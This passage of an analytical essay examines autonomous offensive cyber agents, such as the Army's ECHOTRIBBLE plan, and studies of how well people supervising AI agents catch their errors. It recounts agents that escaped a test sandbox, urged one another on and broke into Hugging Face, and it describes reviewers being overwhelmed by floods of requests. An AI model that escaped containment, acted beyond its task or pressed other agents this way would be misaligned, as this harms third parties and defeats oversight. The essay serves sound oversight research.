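The best argument for letting an attacking agent decide alone is that its operators may be unable to reach it. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems". Jamming can cut the link to an agent, and an air-gapped network has no outside link. If the only alternative is to hit a building with a missile, an agent that stops one program inside it might endanger far fewer people. This supports giving an agent authority in advance for a specific mission, after an officer has compared the alternatives.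 The argument wouldn't apply to an intrusion where the link works.

The risk continuum needs to be applied with some care to attack rather than defence. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime. In a war, the Army can accept more risk to its own computers, but it has much less freedom to accept risk on behalf of civilians abroad, towards whom the law of armed conflict adds specific duties once attacks begin.

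### The path to the target

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant and used to work in cybersecurity for the US government, asked about ECHOTRIBBLE, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" in comments to The Intercept that Bot Mutiny quotes. He imagined an agent that passes through an American water utility because the adversary has hidden its control software there, and takes the utility down on the way.

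This could happen even with a perfect choice of target, because the shortest route to an enemy may lead through a company that doesn't know it is involved. Anderson added that many such organisations, including small businesses and law firms, employ no cybersecurity professional. They might never find out why their computers failed. A limit on the effect alone does not protect them, so the agent also needs a rule for the machines it passes through. For example, it could be allowed to enter only machines whose owner a person has identified, and to damage none of them.

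William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the research organisation RAND, told The Intercept that public AI systems lack the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. ECHOTRIBBLE's design could make this worse. The notice lists small language models that run on the local machine as an option, and an agent cut off from its operators would probably have to rely on one. Small models generally know less than large ones, so the agents with the least human contact could also have the poorest judgment. Giving the agent a fixed list of serial numbers would avoid much of that problem, but the agent couldn't adapt if the target had moved.

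David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that weren't their intended targets. Krueger's view is unsurprising, since he founded an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development, but there is evidence for his concern. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes how some agents broke out of test environments in 2026 and entered outside organisations' systems, though they had no order to attack anyone. An agent built for attack might have tighter limits than a general-purpose one, but it would also have better tools for getting past obstacles, and the Army hasn't explained how its limits would hold.

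An adversary could also turn the agents against their owners. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an Army official who was worried about this for Project Griffin, saying that if adversaries attack the Army's agents, "now we're exposed". An agent inside an enemy network is even easier to capture and study. Its triggers would reveal whom the Army is looking for, and a defender who understood them could make a hospital's server match them. The notice calls for software that shuts down when it detects that someone is analysing it, which reduces the danger but won't stop every analyst.

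### Money and other governments

US Cyber Command, which oversees Army Cyber Command, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The increase is not evidence of a plan for unsupervised attacks, because the figures are requests rather than spending and the budget papers emphasize sorting data and responding to threats faster than people can. A command official told Matishak that everyone there was doing their own "home brew" version of AI. If so, different units may be setting different rules about what an agent can do alone.

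Other governments have published little about how much their offensive cyber software may decide on its own. The principles of Britain's National Cyber Force leave the question open. China came closest to addressing it in a paper submitted to the Geneva weapons talks in 2022. China argued that autonomous weapons are acceptable only if they always remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. An agent on an air-gapped network would fail that test. But the paper concerns lethal weapons, and it would prohibit only those that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them and that they kill indiscriminately, so it doesn't establish what a Chinese cyber unit may leave to an agent.

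In 2018 and 2019, a NATO research group published a more technically detailed design for agents that defend military computers. The group expected these agents to lose contact with people in battle and therefore to act alone, sometimes by deleting software. Its design allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, which is a strict limit for a defensive agent because it stays on a machine its own side owns. But the same rule would allow an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's, which copies itself from one foreign machine to the next, to take destructive actions on every machine it reached.

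## What people supervising AI agents notice and miss

Army Cyber Command's plan to give its agents more freedom depends on soldiers noticing the agents' mistakes. The approvals and stop orders in the other cases depend on a similar ability. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how well people notice such mistakes.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the more of a job a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when the machine fails. She called this an "irony of automation". Later researchers studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make both problems worse, because they produce more material than anyone can read and ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention. Their position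 paper includes no experiment, but other studies have tested parts of the argument.

### Mistakes that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a hidden error that passed the check. The researchers had told the programmers that the check covered only basic functions.

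The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone to the repair itself. Skill seemed to help, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, but these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an officer who has approved many agent requests may be no better than a new one at spotting a bad request.

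In an intrusion, a mistake about who owns a server would be a hidden error.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain some of the increase.

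*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent and its user got a calculation about aquarium tickets wrong in ten of twelve attempts. One participant read in the agent's log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart held two.

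For the last study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. An officer who reads a well-organised request to enter a server could easily make the same mistake.

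### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

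The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check after the automatic one. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. An officer who had to answer for a wrecked hospital server ought to start well above 17 percent. But the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes did not change between the first request and the fiftieth.

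*Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as something that runs out. It concludes that sending a person too many requests can make a system less safe, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. A defender might do this to a military unit by filling a network with machines whose owner is unclear, so that the unit's agent keeps stopping to ask its reviewer.

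### Watching a running agent

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to Anthropic figures from February 2026 reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). So experienced users may be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), rather than losing interest. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

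Interviews suggest that few people watch agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely followed an agent in real time. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with the agent and reviewed the result. When reviewing, many treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. They put more effort into oversight when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

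*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 people on live websites. The method affected how often people faced a problematic action more than whether they corrected it. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to step in once one appeared did not improve as much.

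Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and watched an agent do eight others, all on sites designed to manipulate users. They fell for fewer of the tricks when supervising than when working alone. But they often missed actions that went by quickly, and an agent in an intrusion may take several actions a second.

None of these studies included military cyber operators. Their subjects were mostly programmers, office workers and paid testers, for whom missing an error had few consequences. Trained operators with a lawyer present may well do better. However, dangerous commands are harder to spot in an attack than among routine coding requests, because nearly every command in an attack is meant to get past someone's defences. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a military unit. The tendency to relax after a run of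 successes seems likely to apply, and a unit could check this by testing its own people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which no person had chosen as a target. The company hosts AI models and datasets (and employs Mitchell and Ghosh). The agents ran on models that OpenAI was testing.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the isolation and searched for answers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold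 solutions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, an outside researcher, called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how far its staff were behind:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw some of this |
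| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Responders found a break-in, revoked the agents' access and let the tests resume |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and looked to Hugging Face for answers | No reported alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported alert |
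| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Learned of a break-in from Hugging Face's public notice, and asked as a customer whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert about this led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | – | Connected the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion and that the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible. The Decoder puts the total at roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds.

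Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had warnings weeks before the breach. On 27 June, somebody considered whether to stop the test. But the leaders who handled the incident in July were not aware of what the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A person with the power to stop the agents was available, but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to do so.

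Some of the agents recognised that they had left their task. One reasoned that its attack on a third party was "potentially outside intended scope" but might still get it the solution. Another paused because its task did not cover real systems outside the test. A fellow agent then wrote "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can lead one another into unintended behaviour. A military agent that has to wait for approval must therefore be able to check that the approval comes from a person authorised to give it.

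This was a failure of target selection. OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the agents away from everybody else's computers, and when isolation failed, no person could decide whether Hugging Face was an acceptable target. A military order would name its target more clearly than this test did, but naming the server in the invented operation would not stop an agent that could recognise the dialysis company as out of scope and enter it anyway.

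OpenAI says that the safeguards on its released models would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. An Army official called the Hugging Face incident a "reality check". A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it said it had paused another unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Lawrence reports that several leading AI companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations.

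### What an approval needs

After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, the Social Science Research Council identified four requirements for overseeing agents: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and stepping in soon enough. A person giving approval in a cyber operation has similar needs.

The approver needs *time* to look beyond the request. They need *independent information*, because a log written by the agent can be wrong about something as simple as the contents of a shopping cart. They need *enough knowledge to disagree*, and knowing the matter being decided counts for more here than familiarity with agents. They also need *a real option to refuse*. The experiments provide little evidence on this last condition, since a tester who refuses a command loses nothing. Neil's experience before Glowing Symphony better shows how it can fail,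 because he felt he had to say yes whatever he thought.

A few minutes may be enough to decide whether to approve an exploit if specialists have already reviewed it and the machine is a familiar type. A new flaw takes longer, because the approver also needs test results and advice from someone who knows the government's other operations. Refusing is easier if the agent offers another way in, or if the operation can wait a day.

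Lateral moves are the hardest to approve properly because there may be hundreds of them. Nobody can meet all four conditions each time, and an officer who tries will probably end up like Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth request. The officer's time is better spent on an independently checked list of permitted machines and on requests to go beyond it. At the dialysis company, the officer should see who the customers are and what the connection to the army carries. Someone must also be able to refuse this route even after the agent has spent two days finding it.

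An effect usually happens once, so there is time to prepare. The most important information, such as which hospitals would miss deliveries, often comes from outside the network, and judging it may take a doctor or an engineer as well as a lawyer. If the operator doesn't answer, the agent should do nothing, because otherwise an operator could approve an effect just by being too busy to reply.

A unit could check whether its approvals work by copying Anthropic's experiment. It would occasionally insert a request to attack a machine, one the approver should reject, and count the refusals. It would not carry out the attack even if the request was approved. Telling approvers afterwards what they missed might also help them, as it may have helped the programmers in their second round.

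### Fewer approvals in better places

These results are evidence against requiring approval for every step, but they don't show that people approve everything carelessly. The same Claude Code users who reject 3 percent of single commands reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people are evidently reading the plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which studied users' complaints about agents, recommends that people oversee changes to the terms of the task instead of individual actions. In an intrusion, those changes would include entering a system with a different owner, exploiting a new flaw or causing a new kind of effect.

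The main objection to having people approve less often is that an agent may not keep to the plan. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied assumed that it would, but OpenAI's agents went outside their narrow task. So if people approve less often, something else has to keep the agent within what they approved. Anthropic's automatic check does part of this for programmers by blocking risky actions. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

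A military unit couldn't use that check unchanged, because it screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and most of an attack on a foreign network fits that description. The unit would have to build its own check around its approved limits. Even for ordinary programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.
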